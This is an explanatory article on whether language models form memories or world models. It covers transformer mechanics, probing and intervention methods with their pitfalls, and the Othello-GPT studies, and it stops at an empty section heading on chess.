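# Do language models form memories or models of the world? What tests of their internal representations show

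## What do people mean when they say a chatbot has memories or a model of the world?

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train it on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and companies build chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini around such models. People who study, sell and write about these models often describe them in words normally used for minds, saying that a model knows things, remembers, or has a picture of the world inside it. Some of these descriptions are loose, but others amount to claims that researchers can check, because anyone with full access to a network can record every number inside it while it runs, change some of them, and see what happens to the output.

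The public has heard this claim in several forms. Scientific American's *How AI Knows Things No One Told It*, an article on experiments from around 2023, reported tests suggesting that AI systems "develop internal models of the real world, much as our own brain does". Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, said in the article that such a system "certainly builds some representation of the world", though probably not as humans do. In April 2025 OpenAI announced an upgrade by saying "ChatGPT now remembers more of your past chats". *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) quotes this as an example of companies selling memory as being known. In late May 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, told a New York audience that researchers are making new "beings". *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new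 beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) covered the talk along with a reply from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who thinks the same researchers are making "interactive fiction that is trained to predict the language of actual beings".

People who say a chatbot has memories or a model of the world may mean at least four different things. One is that the model knows facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Another is that it tracks a situation, so that after a story in which a letter moves from a drawer to a coat pocket, something inside the network corresponds to the letter being in the pocket. A third is that it recalls past events, as a person recalls a particular afternoon, and a fourth is that it remembers the user. Evidence for one of these claims is poor evidence for the others. For example, a chatbot that asks about a user's dog by name may be using a note the product saved last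 month, which doesn't show whether the network can follow a story.

The claim about past events is the most contested. Hinton agreed on *60 Minutes* that these systems have experiences of their own "in the same sense as people do", and Marcus disputes this in *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?* The writer Robin Sloan, in *knowledge and memory* (2025), argues that language models have no memory at all because they have no experiences that build on one another. He compares what training leaves in them to inherited DNA. The disagreement is partly about which kind of memory is meant. Psychologists distinguish semantic memory, which is general knowledge held without remembering learning it, from episodic memory, which is memory of a particular event at a time and place.

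### How a transformer produces text

Most of today's chatbots run on transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer's steps are easiest to follow on a short prompt, such as "Ana left Oslo for the capital of France. She is now in". A good continuation is "Paris". To produce it, the network needs the fact that Paris is the capital of France, which isn't in the prompt, and the fact that Ana left for that capital, which is only in the prompt.

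Software first splits the text into tokens, the units that a language model reads and predicts. A token can be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. If each word in the example sentence is one token and the full stop is another, there are thirteen. The network replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that is often thousands long. In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, Hinton explains that two bare symbols can only be the same or different, whereas the vector for "cat" also represents how a cat resembles other things. At this stage, the vector for "in" contains no information about Ana, because it is the same in every sentence apart from information about position.

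The thirteen lists then pass through a stack of layers, dozens of them in a large model. Each layer reads from the list at a token's position and adds its own result to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. A typical layer has two parts. Attention computes, for each position, a weighted mix of information from that position and the earlier ones. A small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) then works on each position separately. Leaving out some rescaling, and writing x_i for the list at position i, a layer does this:

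x_i ← x_i + attention(x_1, …, x_i)

x_i ← x_i + MLP(x_i)

The numbers in these lists, and the intermediate results that produce them, are called activations, and they exist only for one input. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training fixes. They determine how much each earlier token contributes and what an MLP adds for a given input.

A model could plausibly process Ana's prompt in the following steps, though researchers would have to check this in any particular model. At "France", attention brings in information from "capital of", and an MLP adds numbers that favour Paris. At "She", attention brings in information from "Ana". At the final "in", attention gathers the information about her journey that the earlier positions now hold. After the last layer, the list of numbers at that position favours city names, Paris most of all.

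The network uses that final list to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities, say 0.9 for "Paris" and 0.01 for "Oslo". A decoding rule then picks one token. The rule may always take the most probable token or draw at random from the more likely ones, which is why one network can give different answers to the same prompt (Lin, 2026, *Six misconceptions about large language models*). The software appends the chosen token to the text, and the process starts again with fourteen tokens.

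The weights begin as random numbers. In Mounk's *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, Hinton describes how training improves them. The network makes a prediction. A procedure called backpropagation then sends the error backward through the layers and works out, for all the weights at once, whether slightly increasing or decreasing each one would have improved the prediction. Training adjusts every weight slightly in the better direction and repeats the process over an enormous number of examples. Nobody needs to label the data, because the next word in a document serves as the right answer.

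The usual measure of error for one token is −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives an error of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives an error of 4.6. The formula has no term for France, Ana or truth. If the network develops a representation of any of them, it does so because that representation lowered the error.

After this first stage, developers usually train the model further on example instructions and human preferences. Lin stresses that this changes the same weights rather than just adding a filter on top. After training, a chatbot in ordinary use computes with these weights without changing them, however long the conversation.

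### Where the information sits

Lin separates three places in which a chatbot's information can sit, and much of the confusion about chatbot memory comes from mixing them up.

A model's weights hold parametric knowledge, the information left there by training. Lin calls it a lossy, biased compression of the training data. *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton’s weakest argument* quotes and attacks Hinton's similar claim that neural networks are "not storing any text. They're storing these weights." Hinton is right about the storage format, but the text is not always lost. Lin notes that models can reproduce snippets of their training data, especially famous passages and boilerplate.

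The context window is the text a model can use at one time, including the current question, the conversation so far and any document the user has pasted in. GPT-3, released by OpenAI in 2020, could take in about 2,000 words, and later models can take in far more. Once a passage drops out of the window, the model has no access to it unless another part of the product puts it back.

External memory consists of notes, logs or documents that a company keeps outside the model and inserts into the context window when needed. According to *Hypomnemata and the New Industrialization of Memory in GenAI* (Dobson, 2026), the "memory" feature of commercial chatbots puts selected summaries of earlier conversations next to the current prompt and leaves the underlying model unchanged.

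| Claim | Where the information would sit | In Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows facts | Weights | Paris is the capital of France |
| It tracks a situation | Activations, which the network computes from the context window | Ana is no longer in Oslo |
| It remembers the user | External memory, which software inserts into the context window | A saved note that Ana is the user's sister |
| It recalls a past event | In dispute | A record of having read about Ana on a certain day |

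In a language model, a world model is an internal representation of the state of some domain that the network uses to produce its output. It would involve two of these places. Ana's current location would have to be in the activations, because it changes from prompt to prompt, while the mechanism that updates it when she travels would have to be in the weights.

### Does predicting text require a model of what produced it?

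Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, two computational linguists, gave the best-known argument for doubt in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They separate form, the marks or sounds of language, from meaning, which they define as the relation between those forms and what a speaker intends, usually something outside language. They argue that a system that receives only form cannot learn this relation. They imagine a very clever octopus that taps the cable between two stranded islanders and learns the patterns in their messages well enough to impersonate one of them in small talk. But when the other islander meets an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus cannot help, because it has never come across a bear or a stick.

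*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Timnit Gebru and others, supplied the slogan "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by chance). The paper argues that a language model stitches together linguistic forms according to how they tend to combine, without reference to meaning. Lin points out that this argument was one part of a wider critique of the size of models, the origin of their data and the harms of synthetic text.

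The octopus thought experiment is a stronger argument against a system that has overheard some small talk than against one that has processed a large share of everything written about bears and sticks. But if meaning is defined as a relation to things outside language, a network could predict text perfectly and still lack it, however much text it was trained on.

Hinton thinks the critics have the wrong kind of statistics in mind. He told Mounk that a big table of phrases, showing for instance that "chips" often follows "fish and", would predict the next word moderately well, but that to do the best job possible, "you have to understand what the person is saying". He gives the example that when the next word begins the answer to a question, a system that has not understood the question will predict badly. The statistician Andrew Gelman was unpersuaded. In *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding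 “glorified autocomplete”* (2023), he remarks that he spends a good deal of his time in research meetings doing "glorified autocomplete". If an expert can make apt remarks that way, such remarks are weaker evidence of understanding than Hinton supposes.

In October 2022, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the example of a mystery novel in which the detective, on the last page, is about to name the culprit, and the next word is the name (Greenberg, 2022, *What, if anything, do AIs understand?*). He argued that a system that guesses this word well must have grasped something significant about the plot. He later made a stronger claim to the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel: "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" behind it. But he had conceded to Greenberg that "understanding" is a nebulous concept and, unlike prediction, hard to measure.

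Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, objects on other grounds. A world model, as he defined it in a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action. Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, reports his view that systems trained to predict tokens don't understand the world; her firm has invested in AMI Labs, the company LeCun founded to build an alternative. His evidence is mostly about physical skill. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that teenagers learn to drive in a few hours of practice, while there are still no fully self-driving cars, according to IT之家's *“AI 教父”杨立昆：下一代 AI 须理解现实世界*, a Chinese report that relays the Korea Herald. He grants that language models do well at programming and mathematics, where sequences are more predictable. A language model could therefore represent a chessboard accurately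 and still fall far short of a world model as LeCun defines it.

His usage also points to a second meaning of the term. In robotics, games and video, a "world model" is a system built to simulate an environment or predict what an action will do in it. In an AP report of June 2026, Fei-Fei Li, founder of the start-up World Labs, calls "world model" one of the "most overloaded terms in AI today". She divides such systems into renderers, which make convincing images; simulators, which reproduce the physical structure of a place; and planners, which predict what a robot or other agent should do. By contrast, nobody designed the world model that people attribute to a chatbot. If it exists, it arose while the network was learning to predict text, and researchers have to look for it among the activations.

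Without the word "understand", the argument from prediction can take this form:

1. Training makes the network good at predicting the next token across a large and varied body of text.
2. The next token often depends on the state of whatever produced the text or whatever the text describes, such as who committed the murder or where Ana has gone.
3. A network of realistic size cannot predict that well from surface patterns among words alone. It has to represent the relevant state and use it.
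4. So a network that predicts well represents that state and uses it.

The argument depends mostly on its third premise, since developers can measure the first directly and few people dispute the second. One part of the third, that the network has to compress, is hard to deny. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 possible strings of ten, while Hinton puts the training of the largest models at trillions of examples and their size at about a trillion connections. No phrase table could cover that many possibilities. Sutskever further claims that good compression requires learning what in the world produced the statistics, but this does not follow from the numbers. A network could instead learn many partial rules that are more general than a phrase table but fall short of a world model, each reliable in some common kind of sentence. The rule "when someone left X for Y, name Y" would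 place Ana correctly, and a network with thousands of such rules might predict very well without any single consistent record of where people are.

Behaviour alone rarely decides between these possibilities. In a test described in Scientific American, the philosopher Raphaël Millière gave GPT a program for calculating the 83rd Fibonacci number. GPT produced the right answer, but got it wrong when he asked for the number directly, which suggests that it had worked through the program rather than repeated an answer from the web. The commentator Anatol Wegner concludes that coding assistants have no persistent model of the code, citing cases where they fix a second bug by undoing their fix for the first. But partial rules could also explain Millière's result, and the failure Wegner describes could come from an incomplete world model.

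Researchers can test the third premise one domain at a time by examining a network's internals. They need a domain whose true state they know at every step, and a network that predicts it well. In Mounk's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, reduces the work to two questions about a network: "what does it know, and what does it use?" If the premise is true, the network's activations will encode the domain's state, and changing that encoding will change the output to match. A network that predicted well without encoding the state would be a counterexample.

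## How do researchers read a network's internal state?

Bau's two questions require two kinds of experiment. To find out what information a network contains, researchers usually train a probe, a small separate model that predicts one chosen fact from the network's activations. To find out what information the network uses, they edit the activations mid-run and check whether the output changes as they predicted. Either experiment can succeed for the wrong reasons, and much of the work in a good study is ruling those out.

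### A probing study, step by step

Suppose researchers want to know whether a network represents where Ana is. They first choose the fact and its possible values, here Paris and Oslo. This choice limits the study because a probe can find only what somebody thought to look for, as Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method. The researchers then run the network, with its weights fixed, on a few thousand short stories about Ana and save its activations at one layer and one token position, such as the final "in". They label each saved list of numbers Paris or Oslo according to the facts of the story, not the network's output.

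The researchers train the probe on most of the labelled lists and test it on the rest, so it can't do well just by memorising its training examples. But if the Paris stories in both sets mention trains more often than the Oslo stories do, a probe that only detects mentions of trains will still do well.

A linear probe computes a weighted sum. Writing h for the saved activations, w for the probe's own weights (one per activation) and b for a constant, the probability it gives to Paris is

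p = σ(w·h + b), where w·h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible. For a fact with more than two values, the probe computes one such sum for each value and converts the sums into probabilities.

A difference-of-means direction needs no training at all. Researchers average the activations from the Paris stories, average those from the Oslo stories, and subtract:

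d = μ_Paris − μ_Oslo

They can then score a new point h by how far it lies along d from m, the midpoint between the two averages: s(h) = d·(h − m). They interpret a positive score as Paris.

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Say two Oslo stories give the activations (1, 2) and (3, 0), and two Paris stories give (5, 4) and (5, 6). The averages are (2, 1) and (5, 5), so d = (3, 4) and the midpoint is (3.5, 3). The score works out as

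s(h) = 3(h₁ − 3.5) + 4(h₂ − 3) = 3h₁ + 4h₂ − 22.5

A new story produces the point (4, 5). Its score is 12 + 20 − 22.5 = 9.5, so the reading is Paris. Subtracting d moves the point to (1, 1), whose score is 3 + 4 − 22.5 = −15.5, so the reading changes to Oslo.

Subtracting d always lowers this score by 25, wherever the point starts, so the changed reading alone is not evidence about the network. To test the network, the researchers put (1, 1) back into it in place of (4, 5), let the remaining layers run, and check whether it now continues the story with "Oslo".

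Both ways of finding a direction are in current use. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, tried both on a network trained on taxi routes, and the difference-of-means directions identified the taxi's location more accurately. (The "inductive bias probe", which other researchers have applied to networks that predict orbits, is a test of behaviour despite its name.)

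### When the probe does the work

If the activations at "in" contained only a copy of the story's words, a large enough probe could still learn to work out where Ana is, and its accuracy would reflect the probe's own ability to do so. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) makes the general point that a sufficiently powerful probe with enough training data can learn any task from activations that preserve the whole input.

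They measured the problem on ELMo, a 2018 language model with an older design than the transformer. Their probes had to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For comparison they built a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary gets a tag at random and keeps it wherever it appears. Grammar is no help with such tags. A probe can get them right only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang then defined

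selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. The larger probe could memorise nearly any labelling, so its 97.3% is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced accuracy and raised selectivity to 16.6.

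The larger probe also tended to label "Systems" as a plural name in company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", where the correct label was singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe had combined the final "-s" with separate signs that the word was a name, which would make this a rule the probe had learned itself.

Tiago Pimentel and colleagues object to the design of these controls in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). They argue that control tasks are unlike language because each word always gets the same tag, so the best solution is to memorise the tags, whereas in real English "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. Belinkov reports that they also recommended using the most powerful probe available to measure how much information the activations contain. That is reasonable for measuring information, but containing the information is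 not enough for a world model. A network that had merely stored Ana's story would contain all the information about where she is. A world model also needs that information in a form that later layers could easily read, and a simple probe is better for testing this. Belinkov also cites later work which found that Pimentel's proposed replacement for control tasks gives almost the same results in practice.

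Control tasks are still standard. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, presents selectivity as the baseline for judging a probe, and researchers now design the random labels to test for the particular shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the probes predict whether an internal state from a chain of reasoning steps will work when researchers substitute it into the network's computation. States from early in the chain work more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. To control for this, the researchers trained other probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes beat these control probes by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a measure where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

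### When the answer was already in the input

Even a simple, selective probe can succeed when the network has done little with its input. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, propose that a world model counts as "learned" only if no comparably simple function can read the same facts straight from the raw input. This condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because raw data can already contain a lot of structure. For example, counts of which words occur near which others contain a rough linear map of gender and of the relation between countries and capitals. In physics, a theorem of Floris Takens implies that 2n + 1 successive readings of one quantity can be enough to reconstruct the full state of a system with n dimensions. A network that receives such readings may represent the system accurately because the information was already in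 its input.

To check whether a probe's success reflects what the network learned, researchers can train the same kind of probe on the raw input. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) did this for two networks that simulate Atari games, which are world models in the robotics and video sense, not language models. It measured the probes by R², where 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value is worse than that. In Breakout, linear probes on one of the networks, IRIS, read the paddle's position and the game score almost perfectly, with R² above 0.99. But linear probes on the raw pixels did too, so those results don't show what the network learned. For the ball's horizontal position, R² was −1.31 from raw pixels and 0.85 from IRIS. Most of that improvement came from the component that compresses each image before passing it to the transformer,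 where R² was already 0.83.

In the Ana example, a comparable baseline could be a probe that receives only the number of times each word appears in the story. "Ana left Oslo for Paris" and "Ana left Paris for Oslo" contain the same words, so this baseline can do no better than chance on a balanced set of such pairs. A baseline that also receives word order could still answer correctly by looking up the fifth word, which is a reason to vary the sentence structure.

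Researchers also probe networks with random weights. Such a network scrambles its input without necessarily destroying it, and a probe can often recover much of it. Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's word vectors through an untrained network, and a linear probe on the output identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, against 96.6% for ELMo's trained second layer. By accuracy alone, training had added almost nothing, but selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the trained layer. Probes on the untrained network apparently relied on recognising individual words. This was harder to do from the trained layer, so similar accuracy there had to come from other information.

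### A network trained on programs

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, faced both problems at once. They used Karel, a teaching language in which a program steers a robot around a grid. Their version has five commands: move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. Each training text described five starting grids, the five grids that a program produced from them, and then the program itself. They trained a 350-million-parameter transformer from scratch to predict the next token in 500,000 such texts. The texts never showed the grid partway through a program.

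By the end of training, the model could write a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grids. Jin and Rinard saved the model's activations as it wrote each command and trained probes to read the robot's current direction, its position relative to the start, and whether it faced an obstacle. A linear probe scored 63.2 on the three combined, and a probe with two hidden layers scored 82.3. These scores rose during the second half of training along with the model's ability to write correct programs.

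The activations might contain only the starting grids and the commands so far, and the probe could learn to run the program itself because its training labels give the robot's true situation. An ordinary control task can't test this, because random labels would destroy the program's structure along with its meaning. So Jin and Rinard kept the programs and changed what the commands mean. In the "flip" version, left and right turns swap. In the "adversarial" version, "turn right" means move, "move" means turn left, and the other commands change too. They worked out the robot's situation under the new meanings and trained new probes to read it from the same saved activations. If the activations held only the grids and commands, the new situations should have been about as easy to recover as the original ones.

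| Probe | Original meanings | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

The scores fell for every probe. This is evidence that the activations hold more than a record of the text, even though the model was trained only to predict tokens. The drop was smaller for the flip version, as expected if the activations represent the robot's real path, because swapping left and right mostly mirrors that path.

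The headline score of 82.3 overstates the result. The probe with two hidden layers still scored 76.1 on meanings the model had never encountered, so the probe itself could account for most of its score. The evidence about the model is therefore the gap between the two scores. The adversarial gap may also be slightly inflated, because four of the five commands turn the robot in that version, compared with two in the original, which may make the robot's path harder to follow. The flip version avoids this problem, and its gaps are smaller, between 1.7 and 5.9 points. Jin and Rinard also didn't edit any activations, so their study cannot show that the model relied on the robot's situation when it chose the next command.

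### Testing whether the network uses the information

A network can carry information that it never uses. Li and colleagues describe the simplest case, in which the activations have two parts. One part encodes the state of the world, but all the later layers use only the other part. A probe would find the world state in the first part and pass every control above, but it would show nothing about how the network produces its output.

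Mario Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) used a probe for singular and plural to adjust a language model's activations. The model got better at matching verbs to their subjects, which suggests that it was using what the probe had found. Yanai Elazar and colleagues (2021) instead trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, removed the direction it used from the activations, and repeated this until linear probes could read little of the property. Removing some properties that probes had read very accurately made little difference to the model's predictions.

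An intervention is most convincing when researchers predict a particular change in the output and get it. One early example, which Li and colleagues discuss, comes from a network that Alec Radford and colleagues (2017) trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. They found a single unit whose value tracked whether a review was positive or negative. As predicted, the network wrote positive text when they fixed the unit at one value and negative text when they fixed it at another. The unit explains only the sentiment of the text, since it doesn't determine which character comes next.

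Showing that an edit changes a network's output is weaker evidence than showing that it changes the output in the expected way. Zhang shifted IRIS's activations along directions taken from the probes and found that larger shifts disturbed the predictions more, with correlations of 0.96 and above. But a large enough shift in almost any direction will disturb a network's output. Beckmann and colleagues therefore compare edits to their taxi network with edits of the same size along random directions. Researchers who probed networks trained on moves in the board game Othello also went on to edit the representations they had found.

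### How an edit can mislead

An edit to a network's activations can also produce the predicted answer through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily an edit can move activations outside their natural range. If all natural activations lie within a circle of radius r around the origin, combining the first coordinate of an activation at (r, 0) with the second coordinate of one at (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the origin and therefore outside the circle. Grant and colleagues found that three common editing methods, including the difference of means, caused such departures in real networks.

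Moving an activation outside its natural range is often harmless, because the later layers may be unaffected by movement in that direction. The danger comes from hidden pathways, which are parts of the network that are inactive on natural inputs but become active after an edit. In the smallest example, each activation has four numbers, and the network chooses between classes A and B by summing the outputs of three units, with a positive sum meaning A. One of the units computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ and outputs zero whenever the result is negative. It outputs zero for every natural input of either class. The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding this to the class B activation (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The previously inactive unit now outputs 0.5, while the other two output zero. The network's answer flips to A, as the researcher predicted, but only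 because of a unit that plays no part in how the network normally recognises A.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already shown the problem for edits that change only part of the activations, though other researchers disputed how often it arises in practice. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, developed a way to measure it. They planted hidden pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 small up to Qwen2.5-7B, and made sure the pathways did nothing on any test prompt. They then ran 1.4 million edits. Whenever an edit produced the intended answer, they switched off the planted pathways to see whether the edit still worked.

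Measuring how far edited activations lie from real ones was close to useless as a safeguard against false successes. On a task about "he" and "she", two common distance measures did worse than chance at identifying false successes in every model, because those edits tended to be closer to natural activations than the edits that produced genuine successes. Edits trained to produce the desired answer were especially prone to false success. When the planted pathways worked by pushing individual units out of their normal range, they supplied most of the effect in 81 to 100% of these edits' successes on that task.

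Planted pathways show that the problem can occur, but they don't measure how often it does. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, Liu and Chen found signs of it in at most 0.8% of successful edits. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successes on one grammar task looked suspicious, although these came from a search that deliberately excluded the direction most likely to be genuine. Their check can also miss pathways in which each unit stays within its normal range and only the combination is abnormal. On present evidence, a plain difference-of-means edit of modest size in a small model is fairly trustworthy, and an edit found through a long search is less so.

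The size of the change is easy to control in the two-dimensional example. Subtracting d once took Ana's point to (1, 1), close to the real Oslo points. Subtracting five times d, the largest multiple in Liu and Chen's tests, would take it to (−11, −15), far from anything the network has produced. Researchers can instead copy in the complete activations from a real Oslo story. The network produced those activations itself, but they also carry everything else about that story, so researchers can no longer attribute a changed answer to Ana's location in particular.

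Researchers disagree about whether to stay within the natural range. Li and colleagues suggest testing outside it, since a claim about cause and effect should hold for more than the states that happen to occur. Grant and colleagues think the answer depends on the claim. Which pathway produces the effect may not matter to someone who wants to steer a network, but it does matter to someone who says the network ordinarily uses that pathway to keep track of Ana. Claims about world models are usually of this second kind.

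### What a passed test allows one to say

A probe that reads Ana's location accurately from held-out stories shows only that her location is predictable from the activations. If a linear probe also beats its control task, the raw input and an untrained network, researchers can say that training has made her location easy to read. Belinkov thinks probing alone can support little more than comparisons like these. To say that the network uses her location, researchers need edits to the activations that change the answer to "Oslo", leave unrelated answers alone, and outperform random edits of the same size.

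A failed test does not prove that a network lacks the information or doesn't use it. A linear probe can miss information that is encoded non-linearly. In one layer of DIAMOND, the other Atari simulator in Zhang's study, a linear probe for the ball's horizontal position had an R² of −0.27, while a non-linear probe had an R² of 0.91. An edit may also fail because a transformer reads the same information at several layers. Li and colleagues note that researchers may therefore have to edit all of those layers at once.

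Even a complete success applies only to the network and the kind of input that the researchers tested. Li and colleagues call a world model "local" when it works for only some situations, and they suspect that no one will find more than this in a general-purpose system. They add that a network can use an internal model for part of its output and rough rules of thumb for the rest. An experiment on two-sentence stories about Ana could therefore show that a network represents and uses her location in those stories, but finding out whether it can track her location through a novel would take another experiment.

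## Do networks trained on game moves learn the board?

In a board game, researchers know the true state at every step, so they can check whether a network tracks it. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) proposed using chess this way and tested what a network had tracked with short prompts in chess notation, but it did not search the network's activations for a representation of the board. *Emergent World Representations* (2022), by Li, Hopkins and colleagues, did this with a network trained on Othello, a simpler game, and became the standard example in the debate.

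### Why a list of moves does not show the board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Four discs start on the central squares, and black moves first. A move is legal only if the new disc and another disc of the same colour enclose one or more opposing discs in an unbroken straight or diagonal line. The enclosed discs then change colour.

In Li and colleagues' labelling, black starts on D4 and E5, and white on D5 and E4. If black opens at C5, the white disc on D5 lies between C5 and E5, so it turns black. White can now play C4, C6 or E6. If white plays C6, the disc on D5 lies between C6 and E4, so it turns white again.

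The record of this opening is "C5 C6". It leaves out which player made each move and the disc on D5, which has changed colour twice. Late in a game, a disc may have changed colour many times. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that whether a move is legal depends on the discs across the whole board, not on any simple feature of the previous move. A network that receives only the record also has to learn the layout of the board. Its vectors for C5 and D5 start out random, so they don't indicate that the two squares are neighbours.

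### Othello-GPT

Li and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from the moves so far. It has eight layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers, and *From States to Dynamics* (2026) reports that it has 25.3 million parameters. Its vocabulary is the sixty squares on which a player can place a disc. Li and colleagues trained one version on four-fifths of a set of about 140,000 games between human players and kept the rest for validation. They trained another on 20 million synthetic games, in which a program chose legal moves at random.

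On new games, the top predicted move was illegal 0.01% of the time for the network trained on synthetic games, compared with 5.17% for the network trained on human games and 93.29% for an untrained one. To test whether the network had memorised games, Li and colleagues removed every game that opens with C5, a quarter of all possible games, from a new synthetic training set. A network trained on the rest still predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

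They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. The table gives the lowest error rate each kind of probe reached at any layer.

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained on human games | Trained on synthetic games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| One hidden layer | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

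The linear probes did little better on the trained networks than on the untrained one, but the nonlinear probe did far better. Its success must therefore have depended partly on what the networks had learned in training. Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was essentially nonlinear.

Their next experiment tested whether the network used this board. They chose one square, such as D5, and adjusted the activations until the probe read a different colour there. If x stands for the activations and L for the probe's error relative to the new board, each adjustment was

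x ← x − α ∂L/∂x

where α sets the size of the step. They made the edit at the latest move, starting at the fourth layer and repeating it in every later one.

After black opens with C5, white can play C4, C6 or E6. If D5 were white instead of black, C6 would become illegal because it would no longer enclose a black disc, and B5, D3 and F5 would become legal. A successful edit of D5 should therefore make the network drop C6 and add those three moves, even though the moves in its input are unchanged. No legal game can produce the edited board, since black's first move must turn a disc.

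Li and colleagues tested 1,000 edits that produced boards that could occur in play and 1,000 that produced boards that could not. For an edited board with N legal moves, they took the N moves the network rated most probable and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed. The network averaged 0.12 errors on possible boards and 0.06 on impossible ones. Without the edits, its predictions would have averaged 2.68 and 2.59 errors on the same boards. The low count on impossible boards is especially informative because the network could not have learned those responses from similar positions in its training data.

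### Mine and yours

The nonlinear probes might have computed part of the board themselves, and the edits, made by repeated adjustment, might have worked through hidden pathways. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed both doubts by changing the labels. They trained linear probes on the same network to predict whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

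During the opening C5, C6, the disc on D4 stays black, but its label under the new coding changes every turn. D5 keeps the same label even though its disc changes colour every turn.

| Position | Player to move | D4 | D5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Black | black, mine | white, yours |
| After C5 | White | black, yours | black, yours |
| After C6 | Black | black, mine | white, yours |

Suppose one activation, r, is 1 when D4 is mine and −1 when it is yours, and another, t, is 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. D4 is then black whenever r and t have the same sign. A linear probe for "black" would need w₁r + w₂t + b to be positive at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and negative at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Adding the first two conditions gives 2b > 0, and adding the last two gives 2b < 0, so no such probe exists. A linear probe for "mine" does exist, since it needs only r. A probe with a hidden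 layer can detect "black" by computing whether r and t have the same sign, which probably explains why Li and colleagues needed one.

The mine-and-yours coding suits a network that predicts moves for both players, because the same rule then determines which moves are legal on every turn. With these labels, the accuracy of linear probes rose from 90.9% at the earliest layer to 99.6% at the best one. With black-and-white labels, it never exceeded 75.0%.

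Editing also became simpler. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" direction to the residual stream at each layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without an edit and 0.12 with the earlier method. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction left an average of 0.02. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, treats these results as settling whether the probe or the network computed the board.

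*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) calculates how accurately the board can be predicted from where the players placed their discs, ignoring every later change of colour. Its figures imply that this no-flip baseline is about 80% accurate for black, white and empty, whereas its own linear probe reached 74.5%. This suggests that the earlier black-and-white linear probe had shown little. With mine-and-yours labels, a linear probe reached 98.6% and closed 92% of the gap between the no-flip baseline and a perfect score. Reaching that accuracy requires information about which discs have changed colour.

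### Chess, and an estimate of the players' skill

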